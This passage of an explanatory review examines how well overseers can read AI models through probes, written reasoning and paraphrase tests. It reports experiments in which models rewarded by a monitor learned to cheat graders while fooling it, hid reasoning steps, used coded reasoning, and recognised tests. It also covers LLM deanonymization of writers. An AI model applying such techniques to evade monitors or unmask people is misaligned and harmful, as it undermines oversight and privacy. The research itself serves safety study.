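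Choosing the best of many layers inflates the result slightly, and at some layers the AUC was below 0.5. The honesty prompts also differ from ordinary conversations in topic, length and style. The matched pairs make it less likely that the probe was responding only to those differences, but the kind of baseline Garg recommends would show how much the wording reveals.

The same models' outputs almost never mentioned being tested. Another model checked 3,000 outputs from each for signs of awareness and found at least a weak sign in 6.1% of those from Olmo3-32B and only 0.17% of those from Nemotron-49B. Li and colleagues cite reports of much higher rates in other models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

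Heidari and colleagues also compared probe scores with spoken awareness prompt by prompt. The mutual information was below 0.04 nats (about 0.06 bits), hardly higher than for random directions. They conclude that what models represent and what they say are only weakly connected. For some models, though, the output scores varied too little for the mutual information to be high. Nemotron's outputs got the same score so consistently that their entropy, which caps the mutual information, is only 0.02 bits. Olmo3-32B's cap is about 0.34 bits, so its low mutual information is stronger evidence of a weak connection. But every prompt in this comparison came from the honesty test, and a probe could separate tests from real use without helping to predict which of 1,000 tests a model will remark on.

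Steering gave a clearer result. Pushing the activations towards the evaluation side raised the average awareness score, on a scale from 0 to 3, by about 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. The effect on Qwen3-32B was irregular, and some settings made it return empty answers. The direction can therefore affect these models' output, though the experiment didn't measure whether their behaviour improved. Li and colleagues cite other studies in which steering or removing similar directions changed safety-relevant behaviour.

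Some recognition of tests is unavoidable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes clues in the test's environment from clues in the task. If nobody would yet give a task to a real AI system, any informed reader might suspect a test, and disguising the surrounding software better won't help. To measure unprompted awareness of being tested, the institute has a model scan the transcripts and people review the ones it flags. The reviewers catch false alarms, but they can't find awareness that the scan missed.

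### What a text reveals about its writer

People give away facts about themselves without stating them. A comment about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn" suggests that the writer lives in Melbourne. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes of each user, including age, location and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, with accuracy ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. Its accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55% after a commercial tool removed every place name it could find.

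This comparison can't show whether GPT-4 did better than people, because people's judgments were the answer key. The labelers could also see which forum each comment came from, and could search the web for the hardest cases. But they needed the forum names, such as that of a forum about Houston, to determine 51 of the attributes, and GPT-4 inferred many of those from the comments alone. In those cases at least, the model got information from the text that its human readers hadn't.

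People are also bad at predicting what a model will infer. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people short synthetic comments, each of which let a model infer one of the same eight attributes. Participants did little better than chance at identifying the attribute. After learning the answer, they tried to rewrite the comment to hide it and succeeded 28% of the time. Paraphrasing was their most common method but the least effective, and making the comment vaguer worked better. This makes sense if the clue is in what the writer says, since someone who mentions waiting for a hook turn is probably in Melbourne however they phrase it.

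A model can also be confidently wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short exam answers about happiness to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer. Claude Fable 5 made 94% of the matches correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. The other three scored between 23% and 35%, compared with 33% for guessing. Without the list of ages, even the best models estimated the 17-year-old's age to within three years only about a quarter to a third of the time.

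DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. If it divided the remaining 12% evenly between the other two writers, its code length would be about 3.2 bits per answer. Ignoring the answers and giving all three writers equal chances would have done better, at 1.6 bits. Lee tested only three texts and chose them because they defy stereotypes, so the results can't show how often this happens. Lee also doesn't report how people would do on the same task, and they might well make the same mistake.

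A 2024 study found that probes could determine a user's age, gender, education and social status from Llama-2's activations with 94–98% accuracy. Garg trained a classifier on word patterns in the same conversations and reached 92–98%. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes, so a careful human reader might have done about as well. The probes' accuracy therefore can't show whether the model represents more about its users than the text reveals.

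Current models can sometimes identify who wrote a text, which is harder than guessing the writer's age group. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that frontier models name many human authors from a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Having an AI paraphrase the text only partly prevents this, because clues in the content remain. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper says Claude Opus 4.7 recognised her from unpublished drafts. One passage was 125 words long, according to SFist's *writer discovers claude opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026). Piper has published a great deal, so the model had probably seen far more of her writing than of most people's.

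A model with web access needs less prior knowledge of the writer. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, removed names and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News. Their agents identified 226 of the users, and 90% of the names the agents gave were right. These users had originally linked their profiles publicly to their real identities, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

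Lermen and colleagues argue that the agents make the search cheap, at $1 to $4 per profile, where a person might need hours. They don't claim that the agents noticed anything a skilled investigator would miss. If they're right, people could narrow the gap by spending more time, which wouldn't help if they were unable to extract the information at all. The researchers didn't give the same profiles to investigators, so they haven't measured how much the gap would narrow.

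### What a probe adds to reading

An overseer who reads only what the six open models wrote would conclude that they almost never recognise a test. A probe shows that they often have the information to do so. The probe can also help choose tests, because models are less likely to recognise a scenario as a test if its probe scores resemble those of real use.

Conditional probing could measure this benefit directly. A researcher would ask people how likely each transcript is to be a test and use their answers as the baseline B. I_V(h→Y|B) would be the number of bits that the activations add to what people already get from reading. If this were near zero, the probe would only confirm what reviewers can see. Nobody seems to have used conditional probing this way for test recognition.

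A probe score is weak evidence about a single text. With an AUC of 0.7 and normally distributed scores, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of real conversations would catch only about 18% of tests. Even with an AUC of 0.89, it would catch about 54%. This accuracy may be enough to compare two sets of tests, but not to decide whether a model recognized a particular text as a test.

Overseers also need access to the activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders, and someone has to name the property to look for and supply examples of it. A probe for test recognition won't reveal that the model has guessed the reader's age. It can even miss the property it was built for. Heidari and colleagues found that probes on Nemotron-49B's last-token activations could separate tests from real use in the earliest layers but performed near chance in the rest. When they averaged the activations over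 all the tokens instead, probes could also separate the two in the middle layers.

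## Whether a model's written reasoning tells the model more than its overseers

Overseers rarely have access to a model's activations, but they can often read its written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. A monitor, which may be a person or another model, reads this text to judge what the model is doing. This works only if the monitor gets roughly the same information from the text as the model does.

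### The most that reading can add

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, worked out a limit on what a monitor can gain. (Anwar was also the first author of the paper on the gap between two readers, which had different co-authors.) Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning, O the output that follows it, and Y what the overseer wants to know about that output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Let δ be the accuracy an ideal monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt. Then

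0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

where I(Y;Z|X) is the mutual information, in nats, between Y and the reasoning once the prompt is known.

Suppose half of a model's programs cheat, and the reasoning moves an ideal monitor's estimate of the probability of cheating to either 60% or 40%. The reasoning then contains 0.02 nats, or 0.03 bits, of information about cheating. The formula allows a gain of up to 20 percentage points, but the actual gain is 10. The limit can be halved, because the probability of one label can't rise by more than half the total change across all labels.

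Reasoning can contain information about Y without making the monitor more accurate. If 90% of the programs cheat and the reasoning moves the monitor's probability of cheating to either 80% or 100%, the reasoning contains 0.11 bits of information about Y. But the monitor's best guess is "cheats" in both cases, so its accuracy stays at 90%. An overseer who compares only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the reasoning is uninformative.

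Reasoning can also tell a monitor a lot about the output and nothing about Y. Since Y depends only on the prompt and the output, the information splits into two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The last term covers everything else about the output. For example, the reasoning might determine which sorting method a program will use without showing whether the program cheats. Information about the output is therefore necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. This weakens the common reassurance that if a model needs written reasoning to do a task, a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading it.

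The analysis covers only questions about outputs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues say it is unclear whether the analysis also applies to questions about the model itself, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested.

### Two ways for a monitor to fall short

A real monitor has to predict what the model will do and then judge whether that would be bad. Let π be the model's own probabilities for its output after the reasoning, and q the monitor's. Let g be the correct judgment of an output, expressed as probabilities, and v the monitor's judgment. If ε is the average KL divergence from the ideal monitor's conclusions to the real monitor's, then

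ε ≤ average D(π‖q) + average D(g‖v)

and the real monitor loses at most √(2ε) of the ideal monitor's accuracy. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues call the first term the "information gap", although it compares two sets of predictions, not what two readers get from a text. They call the second term elicitation error.

An error of 0.02 nats can lower the monitor's accuracy by as much as √0.04, or 20 percentage points. Suppose that, given the reasoning, cheating is always 60% likely, but the monitor puts it at just under 50%. The monitor then guesses "honest" every time and is right 40% of the time, when it could have been right 60% of the time. Its probabilities are only about ten points off, but they fall on the wrong side of the 50% threshold. Flagging cases at a lower probability would avoid this but cause more false alarms elsewhere.

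If the monitor uses the model itself to predict the output, the first term is zero. This fits an earlier experiment in which a model trained to write coded reasoning was its own best monitor. But the result applies when the model continues from the reasoning to an output, which a separate judge can then check. Asking the model what the reasoning means is a different test, and Amram's chat model failed a similar one even though its probabilities contained the answer.

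Anwar, Bakker and colleagues expect the second kind of error to be more common in current models. A monitor may identify what the model is about to do but accept a misleading justification for it, or follow an instruction planted in the text. Human reviewers can also make both kinds of error, and may understand every sentence of a model's reasoning without foreseeing what it will do next.

### Training a model while a monitor reads

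Anwar, Bakker and colleagues then trained small Qwen models on three tasks that rewarded cheating. In the first, programs earned the reward if they passed two visible tests, even if they failed a hidden third. In the second, a grader for hard maths problems accepted the right answer or any negative number. In the third, models had to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the grader checked only whether the result compiled. The researchers encouraged cheating with training examples in the first task and hints in the second, so the rates don't show how often models would cheat without encouragement.

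Some models also earned a reward when a monitor, another Qwen model, judged their reasoning honest. A further reward encouraged a close connection between reasoning and output. For each problem the model made 16 attempts, and the reward for output o with reasoning z grew with

log π(o|z,x) − log [(1/16) Σ π(o|z_k,x)]

where the sum runs over the reasoning from all 16 attempts. The value is high if the output is much more probable after its own reasoning than after the others. Its average is a lower bound on I(O;Z|X), and computing it requires no examples labelled as cheating. The researchers divided it by the length of the output. In several of the maths runs it came out negative, which true mutual information can't be, so it is more useful as a training signal than as a count of bits.

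| Task | Rewards | Monitor was right | Model cheated | Output was truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Task only | 92.5% | 95.7% | 3.3% |
| Programs | Task and monitor | 28.5% | 72.0% | 25.4% |
| Programs | Task, monitor and connection | 88.9% | 11.9% | 71.2% |
| Maths | Task only | 31.9% | 99.1% | 0.6% |
| Maths | Task and monitor | 6.4% | 96.9% | 1.4% |
| Maths | Task, monitor and connection | 94.3% | 1.3% | 19.0% |
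| Lean | Task only | 16.0% | 85.1% | 13.6% |
| Lean | Task and monitor | 0.8% | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| Lean | Task, monitor and connection | 51.2% | 25.8% | 23.3% |

Rewarding the models for satisfying the monitor taught them to fool it. In the maths task, the model cheated in almost every answer and the monitor was right only 6.4% of the time, so the monitor must have missed nearly all the cheating. The monitor also did badly on maths and Lean when the models had no incentive to fool it. Those models wrote what looked like honest work, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that exploited the grader. A developer can't assume that reasoning will stay informative just because nobody has penalised it.

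The accuracy figures in the last row for each task don't show that the monitor became good at catching the cheating that remained. By a rough calculation from the cheating rates, a monitor that labelled everything honest would have scored 88% on programs, 99% on maths and 74% on Lean. The real monitor scored 89%, 94% and 51%.

The fall in cheating is better evidence. A reward from the monitor can discourage cheating only if the monitor detects some of it, so the reasoning must have revealed more of it during training. The extra reward lowered performance somewhat. Models rewarded directly for correct outputs were right 78% of the time on programs, 24% on maths and 34% on Lean.

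A model could easily earn the extra reward by copying its output into its reasoning. In the Lean task, 53% of the reasoning texts contained the complete output, compared with none when the researchers rewarded only correct outputs. The models often seemed to be writing drafts, and deleting the copied text changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points on any task. The researchers also used this reward to train a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on science questions. When they stated in its prompt that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%. A judge model found an explicit attempt to game the reward in only about 1% of texts. The researchers treat gaming as rare, but the rise in copying suggests that a model can adapt to the reward without stating this in its reasoning.

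### Rewriting the reasoning and training on it

A model might also use details of its wording that carry no meaning for people. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has a test for this, which usually goes by the name paraphrase-and-distil:

1. Collect reasoning that led a trained model to correct answers.
2. Have another model rewrite it, keeping the meaning and changing the wording.
3. Train one copy of the original base model on the unedited reasoning and a second copy on the rewritten version.
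4. Compare the two copies on new problems.

If the wording carried useful hidden information, the second copy should do worse. In 2025, Anthropic ran the test on 10,000 pieces of maths reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite them. The second copy scored roughly one to two percentage points lower than the first, while removing the reasoning altogether lowered the score by more than 50 points.

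Some of the rewriting was crude. In one example, the original reasoning double-checked a correct calculation, but the rewritten version first called the calculation wrong. The second copy still did well, which suggests it didn't depend on fine details of the text. Smaller base models also performed about equally well on the two versions.

The experimenters used the small gap to estimate how much hidden information could help. They thought the rewriting had almost certainly removed at least a fifth of any signal in the wording. If each part of the signal helped equally, the whole signal would contribute at most five times the measured gap, or about 7 percentage points. But the signal may be redundant, in which case removing a fifth of it could have no effect and the estimate would be too low.

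Anthropic included a check for encoded content in its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, and its report on a later model has a section with the same title.

Anwar and colleagues, in their paper on the gap between two readers, tested whether paraphrasing removes hidden signals. They built six test signals of different kinds and tried two paraphrasers on them. The milder one failed to remove five of the six. The stronger one weakened the signals but also damaged content that mattered to the decision in 12% to 24% of the texts, depending on the signal.

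Both possible results of Anthropic's test are therefore hard to interpret. If the two copies perform equally well, there may have been no hidden information, or the paraphraser may have left it in place. If the second copy does worse, the paraphraser may have removed hidden information or ordinary steps of the argument, or the rewritten text might be harder for a base model to learn from. These are good reasons not to treat the test as proof. However, Anwar and colleagues planted their signals deliberately, and paraphrasing might more easily disrupt a habit that a model picked up by accident.

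The base model may also never have learned to use the hidden signal, in which case both copies would do equally well without it. This seems unlikely to matter much for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The copy trained on unedited reasoning performed nearly as well as the model that wrote it, so an unlearned signal could explain little of that model's performance.

Rewriting the text while the model is still reasoning would avoid the extra training, but the setup can itself lower accuracy. In exploratory tests, asking Claude to divide its reasoning into blocks lowered its maths accuracy by 7 percentage points, even without any rewriting. An experimenter would need to subtract that loss, just as the paraphrase tests above subtract the effect of harmless rewording.

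Paraphrasers can also learn to make reasoning clearer to a second reader. Anwar and colleagues trained one on reasoning that used private code words, rewarding it for reducing the gap between two readers and penalizing it if it changed the first reader's answer. It nearly eliminated the gap by helping the second reader rather than by depriving the first of information. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the answers didn't do this. Such a paraphraser could translate a model's reasoning for an overseer, but both readers in this experiment were models, and nobody tested whether people could follow the result.

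### A paraphrase score without training

Paraphrase-and-distil requires training two copies of a model. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, propose a cheaper score that they call paraphrasability. The model writes its reasoning and answer, another model rewrites the reasoning, and the experimenter calculates how probable the same answer is after each version. If p is its probability after the original and p′ its probability after the rewritten version,

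paraphrasability = (log p′ − log p) / −(log p′ + log p)

The score is 0 if rewriting makes no difference and approaches −1 if it makes the answer nearly impossible.

Dividing by the sum of the logarithms keeps the score between −1 and 1, but it exaggerates small changes when the model is almost certain. If rewriting lowers the probability from 99% to 97%, the score is −0.50. A drop from 50% to 40% gives a score of only −0.14, although it is about eleven times as large in bits (0.32 compared with 0.03). It is safer to report the unscaled log-likelihood ratio, log₂(p/p′), as well.

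Liu and colleagues tested the score on versions of OLMo 3 that they had trained to write their reasoning in a code. They used three kinds of puzzle, including date calculations. The score separated the coded reasoning from ordinary reasoning and was negative with each of two paraphrasing models. But the averages in that check ranged only from −0.02 to −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.06. The score can therefore distinguish groups of texts but is little use for deciding whether a particular text contains a code.

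The difference was also clearest early in training and tended to fade later, especially on one of the puzzles. A developer who ran the test only on the finished model could miss a code that the test would have revealed at an earlier checkpoint. Liu and colleagues recommend running the test throughout training.

### Whether models notice the edits

Tests that edit a model's reasoning are easier to interpret if the model doesn't react to the editing itself. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large Qwen3 model. The researchers altered half of the reasoning texts and asked the models which had changed.

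The models did no better than chance when they weren't warned that changes were possible. With a warning, they usually did only slightly better, and the difference often wasn't statistically significant. This was true even when the experimenters deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's work on the same problem.

The models had even more trouble finding a change. On one set of questions, the researchers told them that one step had been paraphrased or deleted and asked where, and their accuracy was in the low single digits. They did better with irrelevant inserted steps, which they found between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but a careful person might find those too.

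Napa and colleagues found no significant difference between how easily models recognised changes to their own text and changes to another model's. A model that relied on a private style of reasoning might recognise changes to its own text more easily, so this is weak evidence that these models don't have one. It is weak because the test relies on asking the models, and a model can use a pattern in a text without being able to report it, as student models in the subliminal learning experiments use patterns in numbers. A stronger test would compare the model's probabilities for its next words after edited and unedited reasoning.

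The result is more reassuring about the editing tests, since a model that can't tell when its reasoning has changed is unlikely to change its behaviour because it suspects tampering. The finding may not hold for the leading proprietary models, which Napa and colleagues couldn't test because the companies don't let outsiders insert text into the models' reasoning.

### Reasoning that is hard to read

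Some models write reasoning that looks strange. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage from OpenAI's o3 worded so oddly that they can't tell whether it is harmless or an attempt at a code. They also cite a 2025 study which found that reasoning models sometimes produce illegible text. The strangeness is weak evidence of hidden content, because training can leave behind phrases that no longer do anything, and a well-hidden message can look normal.

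The safer way to investigate a strange passage is to test its effects. An experimenter can delete or rewrite it to see whether the answer changes, then measure how much a second reader gains from it. If deleting the passage has no effect, people who don't understand it miss nothing about the answer, though it could still matter to another question. If deleting it changes the answer and the second reader gains nothing from it, the passage deserves attention, even if its purpose is innocent.

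A model's reasoning can be easy to read without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. Anthropic distinguishes these two properties and warns that neither is certain. In training experiments by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini rated how easily a typical person could follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4. Every group of trained models averaged at least 3.9, including the Lean models whose monitor was right 0.8% of the time.

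The judge also rated coverage, or how completely the reasoning explained the route to the answer. This revealed a problem on Lean, where the models that had learned to fool the monitor scored 0.97 out of 4, and the extra reward raised their score to 2.47. But on maths, the models that fooled the monitor scored 3.27, almost the same as the 3.33 for the models that rarely cheated. A judge can rate the working as complete without detecting that the final answer ignores it. Comparing the reasoning with the output would catch this more directly than grading the reasoning alone.

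### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A model can also do some of its reasoning internally without writing it down. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues observed this when they rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for solving simple equations correctly while making a monitor expect a wrong answer. The model began to leave out steps, and its responses shrank from about 150 tokens to 100. The monitor rejected nearly all of the reasoning as inadequate, but the model still got almost 60% of the answers right, so it must have been doing some of the missing steps internally. It wasn't very good at this, since it solved almost every equation without the incentive.

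The researchers then added the reward for connecting reasoning with output and ran the training five times. In one run the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote out nearly every step. In three runs it left out fewer steps than before, but sometimes wrote mistakes that it ignored when giving its answer. In the remaining run, the researchers also instructed the monitor to tolerate missing steps, and the model wrote text the monitor couldn't understand and lost most of its ability to solve the equations.

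That last run had by far the highest estimate of mutual information. The estimate uses the model's own probabilities, so it counts any information the model can get from its text, whether or not anyone else can. Calculating the reward from the monitor's probabilities would favour information that the monitor can use. The researchers suggest this but didn't try it, and they expect it to make training harder.

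A 7-billion-parameter model was better at working without writing out its steps and could fool the monitor without losing accuracy. Adding the connection reward helped only a little at first, and the monitor still wrongly rejected 80% of the reasoning. When the researchers also told the monitor to expect missing steps, its accuracy recovered almost completely.

Measures based on the text can't count reasoning that isn't in it. A model may decide to cheat and write nothing about the decision, even if everything it does write is accurate. I(Y;Z|X) may then be zero, and paraphrasing the reasoning won't change the answer, so an overseer who relied on paraphrase tests would find nothing wrong.

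An experimenter can measure how much the model can do without its written reasoning. Liu and colleagues use two such tests. One removes the reasoning and measures how much less probable the answer becomes. The other replaces it with equally long reasoning about an unrelated problem, which gives the model room to compute but no relevant words. If the answer stays just as probable after the replacement, it didn't depend on the content of the reasoning. Both tests correctly identified models that the researchers had trained to have these faults.

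Liu and colleagues chose puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got right 15–18% of the time without reasoning and at least 92% of the time with it. To solve such puzzles reliably, the model has to write out most of its work, though it could still write in a code that overseers can't read. Where accuracy is about the same with and without written reasoning, the text may be no more than an explanation added afterward. But the model may still have used the text, even if it could have answered without it.

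Models can't always use extra text to do hidden work. When Anthropic trained a base model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering maths problems, the model did poorly. But Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models learned to solve problems while writing only dots, so one model's result can't rule out hidden work in others.

Overseers should test what a model can do without written reasoning on tasks that matter for safety, such as planning a data theft, and not only on maths. If the model can do such a task silently, written reasoning that shows no sign of it is weak evidence that the model isn't doing it. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterward. Written reasoning can help with all three, but for steps that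 a model never writes down, overseers have to rely on its actions and, if they have access, its activations.
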